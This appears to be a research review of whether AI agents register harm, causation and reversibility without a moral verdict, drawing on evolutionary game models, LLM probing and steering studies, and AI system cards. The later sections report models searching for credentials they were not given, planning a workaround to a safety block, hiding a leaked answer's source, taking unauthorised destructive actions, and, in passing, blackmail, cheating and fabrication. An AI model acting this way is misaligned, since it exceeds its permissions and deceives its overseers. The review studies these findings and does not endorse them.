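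#### The 2025 study

The earlier model ignored the effort of checking whether a partner feels guilty. Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2025) added a cost $\gamma_s$ for it in *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (*Journal of the Royal Society Interface*). In their model, "social" guilt, which depends on the partner, competes in the same population with "non-social" guilt, which ignores the partner.

Two of the six strategies had no guilt; one always cooperated and the other always defected. The other four defected at first and allowed for guilt, with one strategy for each combination of guilt type (social or non-social) and later behaviour (changed or unchanged). Games lasted ten rounds, and a player who cooperated lost 1 point and gave the partner either 2 or 4.

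In a large population where everyone plays everyone, the social strategy that reforms has the advantage over constant defection if

$$\gamma + (\Omega + 1)\gamma_s < (\Omega - 1)(b - c),$$

where $b$ is the benefit of cooperation to the partner and $c$ its cost. With $b = 2$, this becomes $\gamma + 11\gamma_s < 9$. An agent with a guilt cost of 4 can therefore afford to spend at most about 0.45 on checking. The checking cost counts so heavily because the agent pays it in every round against a constant defector.

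Cimpeanu and colleagues also simulated populations in which agents played only their neighbours. After each step, an agent could copy a randomly chosen neighbour's strategy, and was more likely to if that neighbour had scored higher. Each simulation ran for a million steps, and the researchers averaged the results over the last 100,000. They repeated each condition 30 times on a grid and 200 times on networks in which a few agents had many connections.

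| Population | Social guilt with reform | Non-social guilt with reform |
|---|---|---|
| 100 agents who all play each other | Spreads if checking is cheap, and does best at a guilt cost of about 1 | Does not spread |
| 900 agents on a grid with four neighbours each | Dominates for guilt costs of about 1 to 8 when $b = 2$ and checking costs 0 or 0.1 | Survives in small numbers at some costs |
| 1,000 agents in a network with a few highly connected agents | Results similar to the grid when $b = 2$ | Common at all the costs tested when $b = 4$ |

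Non-social guilt survives in networks because agents that use it can cluster with other cooperative agents, where fewer defectors can exploit them. But guilt does not explain all of the cooperation, because on the grid with $b = 4$, cooperators without guilt dominated over a wide range of costs.

Non-social guilt is simpler because it requires information only about the agent's own actions. Cimpeanu and colleagues describe social guilt as more like a norm, because the agent feels guilty only towards partners who meet a certain standard. Non-social guilt is easier to exploit because it doesn't depend on how the partner behaves. This is a reason to expect evolved guilt to be sensitive to other people's conduct, but checking whether a partner gave up some of its payoff still requires much less than judging that the partner did right.

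These agents track very little about harm. They respond to their own defection, and their guilt penalty is the same whether the partner missed out on 2 points or 4. They cannot repair anything, and all outcomes are equally direct. A more informative simulation would vary the benefit from round to round and include agents whose guilt penalty rose with the partner's loss. If those agents spread while agents with a fixed penalty declined, selection would have favoured tracking the size of a harm.

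### Did the designer make the moral judgment?

A critic could accept that these programs contain no moral verdict but argue that their designers had already made one. EMA's programmers decided that causing another agent's loss should lead to making amends, and they named the pattern "guilt". *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals* says that the guilt counter in the games rises when an agent performs an action "that is considered wrong". The modellers, not the agent, classed defection as wrong, and they wrote the rule that adds 1 to the counter.

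The label "guilt" also depends on an inference from humans. *When It's Good to Feel Bad* points out that evolutionary games contain only players, strategies and payoffs, so they cannot represent an emotional state. A game would run identically if modellers called the cost a tax instead of guilt. If a behaviour spreads in a game, and guilt causes that behaviour in humans, modellers infer that selection would favour guilt too.

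The critic is right that the rules came from the designer's moral judgment, but a program can apply them without repeating that judgment, as it can with a scale of severity. These programs show that a guilt-like response does not require a moral verdict at the time, but not that it would arise without a designer who already had moral ideas.

#### Evolution and learning as designers

One reply is that human guilt had no designer with moral views. In *Guilt for Non-Humans*, Pereira, Han and colleagues argue that natural selection favoured guilt because anticipating it prevents harm and feeling it prompts apologies. They add that guilt can be useful without a human-like body, and that the self-evaluation behind it may be implicit or unconscious. If they are right, a process that makes no judgments, such as natural selection, can pick out the variables that a guilt-like response needs.

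The simulations support only part of this reply. Agents spread by scoring well, so selection, not the researchers, determined which strategies won. But the researchers wrote all six strategies, including the rule that connects defection to self-punishment. As Science News' *Can AI ‘feel’ guilt?* notes, the simulations tested whether guilt could survive and spread, not how it might first emerge. A stronger test would start with agents that could punish themselves after any event, such as defecting, cooperating or losing points, and let random changes produce the rules. If self-punishment after defecting became common, the researchers would not have chosen that connection themselves.

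The reply also leaves open whether the guilt that evolved in humans includes moral judgment, since a process without moral views can produce a creature that has them. The psychologist Michael Tomasello, whom Cimpeanu and colleagues cite, describes human guilt as a judgment about one's own earlier judgment of what was right. If he is correct, natural selection produced a response that includes a moral judgment, unlike the simple version of EMA.

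Reinforcement learning could similarly replace some of the designer's work. A reinforcement-learning agent learns to predict how much reward will follow from each state. A program could compute desirability from a rise or fall in that prediction, and controllability from how much the prediction depends on the agent's next action, so nobody would have to enter these values by hand. But EMA's guilt rule also requires information about what is bad for *someone else*, and the agent predicts only its own reward. A designer who adds other people's losses to the reward is again deciding whose losses count and how much.

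## Whether language models separate the features from the verdict

Unlike EMA, a language model has no hand-written rules to read, so researchers use probes and steering to test whether it keeps facts about an action separate from judgments of it. Most models they have tested this way have 1 to 20 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

### Ingredients of blame

Yu and colleagues compiled 7,639 questions about responsibility and blame, partly from classic psychology scenarios and partly from conflicts people described on Reddit. In one story, a general orders an artillery strike through a platoon leader and a soldier. The general thinks both possible targets are empty, but the other two know that workers are cleaning one of them. The platoon leader chooses that one, and the strike injures the workers. A model must rate each person's responsibility and blame separately as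 "no", "low", "medium" or "high". Two psychologists answered the same questions, and the researchers kept only those on which the psychologists agreed.

Of the 32 models tested, Grok-4.3 matched the psychologists most often, on 58% of the questions. The researchers then trained probes on the internal activations of five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The probes covered five properties: whether the person acted intentionally (intention), acted freely (voluntariness), could foresee the outcome (foreknowledge), could have prevented it (controllability) and had a duty to prevent it (obligation). For the psychology scenarios, they tested each probe on a type of event left out of its training data, such as drowning.

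They also steered the models along each probe's direction. Steering passed their test if significantly more than half of the answers moved as theories of blame predict, relative to each of three baselines: no steering, a random direction, and a direction learned from scrambled labels.

| Property | How well probes read it | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Nearly 90% in the three larger models (guessing gives 50%) | Moved both judgments in all five models |
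| Obligation | Nearly 90% in the three larger models | Moved both judgments in all five models |
| Foreknowledge | Less well, especially in the two smallest models | Moved both judgments in the Llama models but only responsibility in the Qwen models |
| Voluntariness | Varied between models | Worked in all five models, but only at some layers |
| Controllability | Varied between models | Worked at a few isolated layers |

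Steering worked best in the middle of the network. Sixty percent of the way through the layers, 33 of the 50 combinations of model, property and judgment passed, compared with 9 at the last layer.

These models therefore represent some ingredients of blame that a probe can detect and that can affect the models' answers. But none of the five properties is causal directness, reparability or expected harm. Yu and colleagues treated causation as part of the story and did not label or probe it. Controllability is about preventing a harm, not undoing it. Foreknowledge comes closest to expected harm, because people can usually foresee an outcome only if it was reasonably likely, but it leaves out how bad the outcome is.

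The main probes also read the model's activity after it had reasoned in writing and just before it stated its judgment. A state found at that point could be a by-product of the verdict. To check this, the researchers trained probes on the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. These probes were slightly more accurate, averaging 73.8% compared with 71.1% for the main probes. Steering at that token also changed some final answers, mostly in the Llama models. The written reasoning therefore did not create these states. But the question might have created them, because every prompt had already asked how responsible or blameworthy someone was.

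When Llama 3.2 1B, one of the five models, ranked the people in a story by blame, its rankings had almost no relation to the psychologists' (an average correlation of 0.009). Yet steering it along the directions for intention and obligation changed its answers as the theories predict. Steering can evidently change a model's answers even if the model makes poor use of information about intention and obligation without steering. Removing that information, as in Harding's test, would show whether the model relies on it.

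### From anger to guilt

In an earlier experiment, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) asked a model to name the emotion felt by the writer of a short account of an event, without asking it about responsibility or blame. The experiment, reported in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, used 6,800 accounts whose writers had reported what they felt. The writers had also rated their appraisals of the event, including how pleasant it was and how far they or someone else had caused it.

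The researchers found a direction for each appraisal in Llama 3.2 1B and removed whatever it shared with the directions for the other appraisals. They then added or subtracted it at a middle layer:

| Change to the model's activity | Answers that became more common |
|---|---|
| More "someone else brought it about" | Anger |
| Less "someone else brought it about" | Guilt |
| More pleasant | Joy and pride |
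| Less pleasant | Sadness, guilt and anger |

The pattern resembles EMA's rules for anger and guilt, but nobody wrote those rules into the language model. The same changes gave implausible results in early layers and had no effect in late ones, so the model seems to compute the emotion in its middle layers.

Tak and colleagues caution that the appraisals may only correlate with the emotions, or that the emotions may influence the appraisals. The appraisal of agency is also much cruder than causal directness, since it covers who brought about an event but not how many steps or choices came in between. The model was also classifying a stranger's feelings, and a model that uses "someone else did it" to choose the word "anger" may not use "I did it" to decide whether to restore a file.

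### Harm and refusal

Developers train language models to refuse some requests, so researchers can compare refusal with the model's internal state for harm. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that the two have different directions in the model's activity. The researchers compared activity at the last token of the user's request with activity at the end of the whole prompt, a few formatting tokens later. Requests were grouped by whether they were harmful at the first point, and by whether the model was about to refuse at the second. A model could register a request as harmless and still refuse it.

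Steering a harmless request in either direction could make the model refuse, so the researchers needed another way to distinguish the two directions. They added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering a harmless request towards "harmful" changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering it towards "refuse" generally left it at "No".

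The change to "Certainly" is good evidence that the harmfulness direction represents harm, because steering a model towards refusal should not make it agree. The unchanged "No" is weaker evidence about the refusal direction, because "No" is a typical refusal word and the steering may have produced it directly, regardless of how the model represented harm.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found a similar separation in a multilingual model. At every layer, the change in activity that accompanied refusal was nearly at right angles to the harm direction. The cosine between them, which would be 1 if they were the same and 0 if they were at right angles, was at most 0.10. The harm signal was weak and peaked in the middle layers, while the change that accompanied refusal kept growing towards the final layers.

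However, a model could refuse a request without condemning it, because it has learned to decline requests of that kind. Evidence that a model separates harm from refusal therefore doesn't establish that it separates harm from a moral verdict. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compares all three. Just before the model answers, the directions for refusing and disapproving had a cosine of 0.10 in OLMo-3 and 0.08 in Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen2.5 7B the cosine was 0.32, and the separation was less certain.

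Another experiment, on OLMo-3 alone, used 42 pairs of matched requests. Reblitz-Richardson copied part of the model's activity from one request into the other, starting with a single harm direction and then adding more of the activity that carries moral content. Copying more of this activity changed the model's moral judgment more, but copying the harm direction alone changed refusal about as much as copying the rest with it. About three-quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the activity that carries moral content.

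OLMo-3's refusals, then, respond to harm but are unaffected by much of what the model uses for moral judgment. This is close to tracking harm without making a moral verdict. The finding may not hold for other models, since a cross-check on Llama suggested that its refusals draw on moral content more broadly, and the result for Qwen was unclear.

It is also uncertain whether "harm" here means expected harm. Reblitz-Richardson treats the harm direction as one part of the model's moral content, and people would presumably also condemn most requests they label harmful. A better set of requests would separate expected harm from wrongdoing. Someone about to mix two cleaning products without knowing that they give off a poisonous gas is in serious danger but doing nothing wrong. Someone who wants help breaking a promise that no longer matters to anybody may be doing wrong but will cause almost no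 harm. A state that tracked expected harm would respond strongly only to the first request.

### One circuit for many kinds of judgment

A model could represent "harmful" and "intended" along separate directions and still feed both into one judgment. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, looked for the parts of a model that produce the judgment. If a model completes "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" with "wrong", the parts that produced that answer could be responding to the moral content, to conduct that is open to criticism of any kind, or only to the word "morally".

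To separate these possibilities, the researchers wrote pairs of phrases that differ by one to three tokens:

| Standard | Better version | Worse version |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | Comforting a crying child | Mocking a crying child |
| Prudential (one's own interests) | Inspecting the tent before a trip | Forgetting the tent before a trip |
| Etiquette | Greeting the host at a party | Avoiding the host at a party |
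| Aesthetic | Trimming a mansion's hedges | Hacking a mansion's hedges |
| Epistemic (use of evidence) | Verifying a surprising statistic | Trusting a surprising statistic |

Other pairs described things, such as a harvest after steady rain or after drought. Five people rated the pairs without knowing the intended categories, and 227 pairs passed. The researchers gave these to 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, ending each phrase with "is morally" or just "is". A model's score for a phrase was the probability it gave to 14 approving words, such as "acceptable", minus the probability it gave to 14 disapproving ones, such as "wrong". Its preference was the difference in score between the better and worse versions.

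#### Shares and ratios

The study concentrates on attention heads, the components of each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. To measure what a head contributes, the researchers ran the worse version of a pair but copied in that head's output from the better version. The resulting change in the score is the head's effect, $e_{ih}$ for head $h$ on pair $i$. They then divided it by the effects of all the heads:

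$$\text{share}_{ih} = \frac{|e_{ih}|}{\sum_{h'} |e_{ih'}|}.$$

Suppose a tiny model has three heads, with effects of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on a moral pair and 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 on an etiquette pair. Every effect is twice as large on the moral pair, but this doesn't show that the heads specialise in morality, because each head's share of the total effect is the same on both pairs (60%, 30% and 10%). The ratio of moral share to etiquette share is therefore 1 for every head, whereas a head that specialised in morality would have a ratio well above 1.

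Liga and colleagues had already used a separate set of moral pairs to pick the ten heads in each model that looked most specific to morality. On the new pairs, they divided these heads' share on moral pairs, such as those about cruelty, by their share on pairs with other standards, such as bad manners and careless reasoning. Averaged over the 14 models, the ratio was 1.00 with the word "morally" (97.5% interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). Both intervals lie between 0.8 and 1.25, the range the researchers had decided beforehand would count as no meaningful specialisation.

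The models also relied on these heads. When the researchers replaced the heads' output with its average, a typical model's moral preference fell by 23% with "morally" in the prompt and by 18% without it. Its preferences on the other standards fell slightly more. Most of the preference remained, so the ten heads are only the core of a larger circuit.

The rest of the circuit seems just as general. The researchers computed a direction from the acceptable and unacceptable versions of the *non-moral* pairs and added it to the models' activity. In all 14 models, approval rose for moral phrases, non-moral phrases and descriptions of things.

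#### Without a request for a verdict

When prompts contained only a phrase and the word "is", the approving and disapproving words received just 2% to 3% of the probability, because a sentence can continue in many other ways. The models still leaned towards approval for the better version in 94% to 97% of pairs. Removing the ten heads cut this preference by 24% on moral pairs and 22% on the others, while removing ten random heads cut it by 3%.

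The circuit also mattered for text the researchers had not written. They tested it on 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, a standard collection labelled for acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. Removing the ten heads reduced the difference in score between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for random heads.

These results suggest that models evaluate what they read without being asked to. But the researchers measured the evaluation through good-or-bad words, so the results don't show that it guides a model when it writes something else, such as a command to delete a folder. In a further test, closer to what an agent does, the models had to choose between the two versions of a pair, labeled "Option A" and "Option B". They usually chose the better version. In about half of the models, removing the ten heads did more damage than removing any of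 the random sets of heads. In the other half, the evidence that choices depend on this circuit is weak.

#### Bad for someone

The circuit also operates when there is no conduct to judge. In 58 further pairs, something good or bad simply happened to a person, such as winning or losing a village raffle. When the prompt did not contain "morally", the ten heads had the same share on these pairs as on the pairs about non-moral conduct. That share was about a fifth higher than on descriptions of things. This result is less secure than the main one because language models, not people, checked the pairs.

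If this finding holds, the circuit does something close to appraisal, because it registers whether an event is good or bad for someone. Losing a raffle is bad for the loser but wrongs nobody, so activity in this circuit is not a sign that a model has judged an action to be wrong.

### What sets moral cases apart

The models distinguish moral cases from other kinds. Given a phrase followed by "is a matter of", each of the 14 models favoured the standard that human raters had chosen in 81% to 92% of cases, where guessing among the five standards would give 20%. In the eight smallest models, the researchers could also read this information when the prompt did not ask for it. The information has a small effect on how bad these models rate a case. When the researchers removed the direction linked to moral words, the preference on moral pairs fell by 2% to 11% in seven of the eight models, while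 the preference on other pairs fell less or not at all.

Liga and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into a large set of recurring patterns, and found patterns that were much more active on moral prompts than on neutral ones. In one model, the average activity of these patterns on moral prompts fell from 0.150 to 0.007 when the researchers replaced the final "morally" with "typically". On neutral prompts, it rose from 0.001 to 0.096 when they ended the prompt with "morally". The patterns were mostly responding to the word, and researchers who tested only prompts containing it would have mistaken them for a moral sense. Evidence that a model tracks blame-relevant features therefore has to hold when moral words are removed.

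Other researchers have found more structure in how models represent morality. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports organised representations of different moral concerns and tests how intervening on them changes moral judgments. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained separate probes for six concerns, including care, fairness and loyalty. The probes' directions had an average cosine of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts, so the moral concerns share something. Reblitz-Richardson leaves open whether what they share is moral or just emotional. Given the general circuit that Liga and colleagues found, it could also be a general representation of good and bad.

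Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on dilemmas, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain, and concludes that the model represents the tension between two concerns and "not a pre-resolved judgment". That conclusion would be evidence that moral content can be present without a verdict, but the experiment can't establish it. The probes learned to tell dilemmas from neutral sentences, which they could do without detecting a verdict even if the model had formed one. Testing for a verdict would require comparing dilemmas that the model resolves in opposite ways.

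#### Harm to others and harm to oneself

Liga and colleagues wrote 23 sets of "twins", which describe the same risk but change who bears it. In one set, a driver leaves without fastening a child's seat belt in one twin and their own in the other. They tested the 14 models on the twins with and without the word "morally", which gives 28 combinations of model and wording. In 11 of these, the model's preference for the better version was stronger when the risk fell on someone else. It was never significantly weaker.

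Expected harm alone would not explain this difference if the injury were equally likely and equally bad for both people. The models may be giving extra weight to other people's losses, or responding to the fact that an adult can accept a risk for themselves but not for a child. Either would go beyond estimating harm, towards judging it morally.

The results from inside the models were less clear. Some groups of neurons had seemed specific to moral pairs, because removing them weakened moral preferences and barely changed the others. But on the twins, removing them weakened both preferences by similar amounts. These neurons apparently respond more to the kind of situation, such as a car journey without a seat belt, than to whether someone else is at risk. The models still contain information about who bears the risk, since a classifier trained on the main pairs picked out the moral twin 90%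 of the time.

The twins suggest a simple experiment with the disk-space agent. The folder could hold either the agent's own working notes or a colleague's, and either set would take the same number of hours to recreate. An agent that tracked only lost hours would treat both cases alike.

### Two readings of the evidence

One way to read these studies is that a model keeps facts about an action, such as who caused it and whether it does harm, apart from any verdict, and reaches a verdict only when something calls for one. The other is that a general good-or-bad evaluation is always running and that the facts feed into it whether or not anyone asks. The four tests for tracking show how far the evidence goes:

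| State | Can a probe read it? | Does changing it change the output? | Without a request for a judgment? | Without moral words? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention, obligation and other ingredients of blame | Yes | Yes, most reliably for intention and obligation | Not tested | Not tested |
| Appraisals of pleasantness and agency | Yes | Yes, in one small model | Partly, since the model had to name an emotion | Not tested |
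| Harmfulness of a request | Yes | Yes | Yes, for ordinary requests | Not tested |
| General good-or-bad evaluation | Yes | Yes | Yes, though measured through good-or-bad words | Yes, without "morally" |

The general evaluation does best, but it is not one of the three blame-relevant features. Harmfulness comes closest to being one, but nobody has yet separated it from what people condemn.

The two readings are partly compatible, because a model could store the facts separately and also evaluate them constantly. They differ on whether a fact can affect behaviour without passing through the evaluation. OLMo-3's refusals suggest that it can, since they responded to harm but not to most of the moral content behind the model's judgments. But that experiment did not test the general circuit, which refusals might also depend on.

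If the second reading is right, a critic could say that the model is always passing moral verdicts, because it rates an action as bad and also registers that the matter is moral. Together these come close to "morally wrong", and the smaller models represent both without being prompted. The best reply is that the two are only loosely connected. When Liga and colleagues removed the information that a matter was moral, at least 89% of the preference remained, so most of what makes these models rate cruelty as bad does not depend on classing it as a moral matter.

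In the 14 models that Liga and colleagues studied, the attention heads that produce moral judgments also produce judgments about hedges and statistics. This overlap makes it harder to show that a model has not made a moral judgment. If moral judgment had a separate circuit, a researcher could check whether it was inactive while an agent chose what to delete. In these models, the researcher instead has to find out what the choice depends on.

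In the disk-space task, that would mean running the agent once unchanged, once without the evaluation heads and once without the direction for moral words. Suppose the unchanged agent archives the folder.

| What the agent does | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Still archives the folder after either removal | Permanence or expected harm affects the choice by another route |
| Deletes it only when the evaluation heads are missing | The choice depends on a general sense that the loss is bad |
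| Deletes it when only the direction for moral words is missing | The choice depends on treating the deletion as a moral matter |

The first result would be the hardest to interpret. Removing ten heads took away only about a quarter of the models' preferences, so the agent might still protect the folder because of the evaluation that remains. The researcher would need to remove more of the circuit and check that the agent could still tell which option was permanent.

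## How training on language changes the way a system evaluates its own actions

In most experiments on how language models judge conduct, the model reads about somebody else, such as a general who orders a strike or a driver who leaves a child's seat belt unfastened. An AI agent has to evaluate its own actions, usually in the middle of another task. The most direct evidence on how models do this comes from system cards, the safety reports that Anthropic publishes with its new models.

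### Inside a model that is breaking a rule

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview examines early versions that sometimes took reckless or destructive steps to finish a task. Anthropic believes such steps are much rarer in the final version. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to break the activity of one layer about two-thirds of the way through the model into recurring patterns. Anthropic calls these patterns "features", but they are not blame-relevant features. For each pattern, the researchers show the passages of text that activate it most and the words it makes the model more likely to produce. They also trained an earlier version of the model to describe in ordinary language the activity at a given token. These descriptions can include invented details, so the researchers gave most weight to ideas that came up repeatedly.

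Four episodes bear on whether the model was judging its own actions:

| What the model did | Patterns that became active | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Emptied files that it had no tool to delete | "Guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" | The task required deleting files |
| Searched for login credentials it had not been given | Security risks and data leaks; unsafe or risky code | No clear sign that the model represented the search as wrong |
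| Planned a way round a block on a dangerous setting | Policy violation, evasion and secrecy | The decoded descriptions presented the plan as legitimate |
| Came across an answer it had been told not to read | None of concern during the search; cheating once the answer appeared | One description read "I cannot undo seeing this information" |

In the first episode, a bug in a training exercise had left the model without a deletion tool. Anthropic accepts that emptying the files was a valid solution, but worries that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore an implied restriction even when it "internally represents" doing so "as morally wrong". None of the three blame-relevant features explains the guilt pattern well, because the files' contents were meant to be removed anyway and emptying a file is no more direct or permanent than deleting it. The missing permission may have triggered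 the pattern, or the pattern may reflect a link between workarounds and guilt in human writing.

One episode cannot settle this, especially since the researchers found it by searching for transcripts where such patterns were unusually strong and picking out the concerning ones. Interpreting it would require knowing how often the guilt pattern is active when the model does something similar with permission.

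The credentials episode is closer to an example of tracking risk. A user had asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model lacked the credentials to sign it. The security pattern became active when the model started searching for credentials and strengthened as the search became more intrusive. Anthropic concludes that the model had some awareness that its actions might be unsafe or cross a boundary, but finds no clear evidence that it knew they were wrong.

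In the third episode, a separate safety program blocked the setting. The model agreed with the block, then planned a workaround. The written plan didn't mention concealment or policy violations, but the patterns for both were active. Anthropic interprets the patterns as a sign that the model was tracking that it was getting round a check, "but not that it thinks circumvention is wrong". If that is correct, the model was tracking a property of its own action without judging the action.

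In the fourth episode, the model accidentally found the forbidden answer when it ran an overly broad search while fixing an unrelated problem. The ban was already in the instructions, so the patterns for cheating weren't responding only to its wording. A pattern labelled "point of no return" also became active when the model noted that it now had the data. This looks a little like tracking reparability, although the model couldn't undo its knowledge of the answer, as opposed to a harm to someone. The model then submitted the leaked figure without saying where it came from.

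### Steering towards and away from the transgression

The researchers steered the model in the credentials episode by subtracting or adding the "unsafe and risky code" pattern. Subtracting it made the model less likely to search for credentials, because the model tried ordinary methods without considering a search. Adding a moderate amount also made a search less likely, but because the model stopped and refused to continue, calling the task unsafe. In some other tasks, adding a moderate amount made the unwanted action more common, and refusals became the main response only at higher strengths.

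Anthropic explains these results by saying that the pattern has a "dual role", since it seems to represent both the idea of the transgression and a negative connotation. A small increase in the pattern activates the idea, while a large one engages what Anthropic calls a "guilt/refusal circuit".

The evidence for the negative connotation is suggestive but weak. The ten emotion vectors most similar to the pattern's direction were all for unpleasant, agitated emotions, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". But the cosine for these three was only 0.13, not much higher than the values that researchers took as evidence of separate directions for harm and refusal. Hatred, disgust and rage are also closer to an observer's reaction to someone else's misconduct than to guilt. The researchers observed refusals, and "guilt" is their interpretation. The experiment on OLMo-3 suggested that models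 can refuse without condemning.

This pattern still passes more of the tests for tracking than most states found in laboratory studies. The researchers could read it and use it to change the model's behaviour, and the model was doing an ordinary programming task without being asked for a judgment. What the pattern tracks is less certain, because programmers call code "unsafe" both when it could do damage and when it merely breaks good practice.

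#### Irreversible actions

A second set of experiments examined irreversible or hard-to-reverse actions that the user had not properly authorised, such as deleting files nobody had asked the model to delete. The researchers took real transcripts, cut them off just before the destructive step, and had an early version of the model continue them many times.

| Steering towards | Thinking before acting | Destructive actions |
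|---|---|---|
| Pleasant emotions ("peaceful", "relaxed") | Less | More |
| Unpleasant emotions (frustration, paranoia) | More | Fewer |
| Careful personalities ("perfectionist", "cautious", "analytical") | More | Fewer |

Even without steering, pleasant emotions were on average more active before a destructive step than before a pause to think. Anthropic suspects that positive emotion pushes the model to act, while negative emotion makes it stop and consider the risks. Calmness doesn't always have this effect, since steering an earlier Claude model towards "calm" reduced blackmail and cheating.

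The experiment shows more about what leads the model to consider an action's risks than about how it represents them. An agent that avoids a destructive step when it thinks first, but takes it when it doesn't, presumably has the relevant information in both cases but uses it reliably only when it thinks. The two-year-olds in Vaish's study similarly seemed to register their part in a mishap without acting on it. Extra thinking might also lead the model to a moral verdict, so a researcher would have to check whether that thinking was about permanence, permission or wrongness.

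#### The effect of later training

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further to be a useful assistant, a stage called post-training. To find out which stage produced the misbehaviour, Anthropic had both the text-predicting version and the finished model continue transcripts that stopped just before a bad action. Post-training increased cheating on tasks and overeagerness the most, and modestly reduced concealment and destructive actions. Many of the tendencies were therefore present before post-training.

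This comparison is limited because the transcripts came from the post-trained model, and a model that only predicts text may continue a transcript badly because the transcript has already started to go wrong. The researchers also couldn't trace most of the changes to particular patterns, because a pattern's effect on behaviour often changed during post-training. In some cases they had more success searching the training data, where they found examples that had reinforced very similar behaviour.

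### Later models

The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 states that Mythos 5 sometimes acts recklessly or destructively in pursuit of a user's goals, and that it "is aware that these actions are transgressive while it engages in them".

The researchers are more cautious in the detailed section, where they used a natural language autoencoder, which translates a model's activity into short descriptions. They warn that it can hallucinate, and that a description shows only that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that it is reasoning about the concept or acting on it. In one episode, the model described a missing image in detail, while the decoded descriptions repeatedly called its answer fabricated. This is good evidence that the model's activity carried information about the fabrication, but weaker evidence that the model disapproved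 of it.

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 sorted similar findings into groups. Most came from an early version of the model, and the researchers selected transcripts that their monitoring had already flagged. In one group, which they called "awareness of wrongdoing", the model did something it represented as "wrong or against the rules" but described it as routine.

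In another group of cases, the model took a consequential step that the user hadn't requested, while mistakenly representing the user as having approved it. In yet another, the model reasoned at length about whether to do something harmful, although the decoded descriptions suggested that it had already decided. If those descriptions are accurate, explicit moral reasoning can come after the evaluation that guides the action. Anthropic does not regard any of these groups as a sign of serious misalignment.

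#### Against the rules, or wrong?

"Wrong" and "against the rules" are different judgments. A chess player can know that a move is illegal without thinking it immoral. Three situations on a shared server would help to separate rule-breaking, harm and moral wrongness:

| Situation | Breaks a rule | Harms someone | Open to moral criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes an empty folder that it was told to leave alone | Yes | No | Slightly |
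| An administrator authorises the agent to delete a colleague's only copy of her work without asking her | No | Yes | Yes |
| A failing disk destroys the colleague's only copy | No | Yes | No |

A pattern that tracks rule-breaking should be strongest in the first situation. A pattern that tracks harm should be about equally strong in the second and third, and one that amounts to a moral verdict should be strong mainly in the second. Until someone runs a comparison like this, the patterns for risk and for bypassing a check look more like tracking features of an action without a moral verdict. The guilt pattern in the emptied-files case is the best candidate for an unstated moral verdict.

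### Features taught through statements

Models pick up much of what they know about harm incidentally, but developers also teach some of it on purpose. Anthropic's constitution for Claude is a long document about how the company wants the model to behave. Anthropic describes the aim of post-training as an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in that document. The version published in January 2026 includes a list of considerations for deciding whether to help with something that might do harm, and the list covers all three blame-relevant features:

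| Blame-relevant feature | What the constitution tells Claude to consider |
|---|---|
| Causal directness | Whether Claude would contribute directly or be a distant cause, and whether the harm would come about through someone else's free choice |
| Reparability | How reversible the harm would be |
| Expected harm | How likely and how severe the harm would be, how many people it would affect, and how much Claude's help adds to what is freely available |

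The last item in the table compares the outcome with a baseline of what would probably have happened anyway. The constitution groups reversibility with severity, as someone might if they saw a repairable loss as simply a smaller one. It does not ask Claude to multiply probability by severity. Other considerations, such as whether the people at risk have consented and whether the user seems malicious, are closer to the usual grounds for blame.

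Most of the list concerns other people's requests. When the model itself acts as an agent, the constitution advises special care before potentially destructive actions, because that is when stopping to ask a person is most worthwhile.

Teaching a feature through statements differs from building it into a program or having it evolve. In POLAR, the program that blocks actions an agent cannot undo, the designers connected the recoverability score to the block, so it affects every decision. A model that has learned the sentence "consider whether the harm is reversible" may be able to repeat it without applying it. Practice can make applying it automatic, as when a learner driver starts out reciting "mirror, signal" and later checks the mirror without thinking. The experiments on destructive actions suggest that early versions of Mythos Preview had not yet reached this stage, since the model was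 more careful when it stopped to think.

The constitution also presents the features as reasons for or against acting, so a model trained on it learns them as part of deciding what it should do. This decision need not be a moral verdict. For example, a model could decline to delete a folder because the likely loss exceeds the benefit. But this training makes it less likely that a model will represent an action's permanence without ever connecting that to what it should do.

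### How this differs from built and evolved appraisal

A programmer can remove EMA's "guilt" label without changing what the character does, but nobody can separate the label from the behavior so cleanly in a language model. The model learned about causing harm from stories, court reports and arguments, which usually also convey what the writer thought of the person responsible. Given that training, one would expect the dual role of the "unsafe and risky code" pattern, in which the description of an act and the reaction to it seem to share a direction.

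A language model has also learned about consequences mainly from descriptions of them, whereas a child who breaks a toy has to face its owner. Human descriptions can include things that don't apply to a machine. Anthropic reports that, during a long programming session, the decoded descriptions of Mythos 5's activity mentioned tiredness and "visual fatigue", although the model has no eyes. Either the model was representing its situation in terms taken from human writing, or the decoder, which also produces language, added the phrase.

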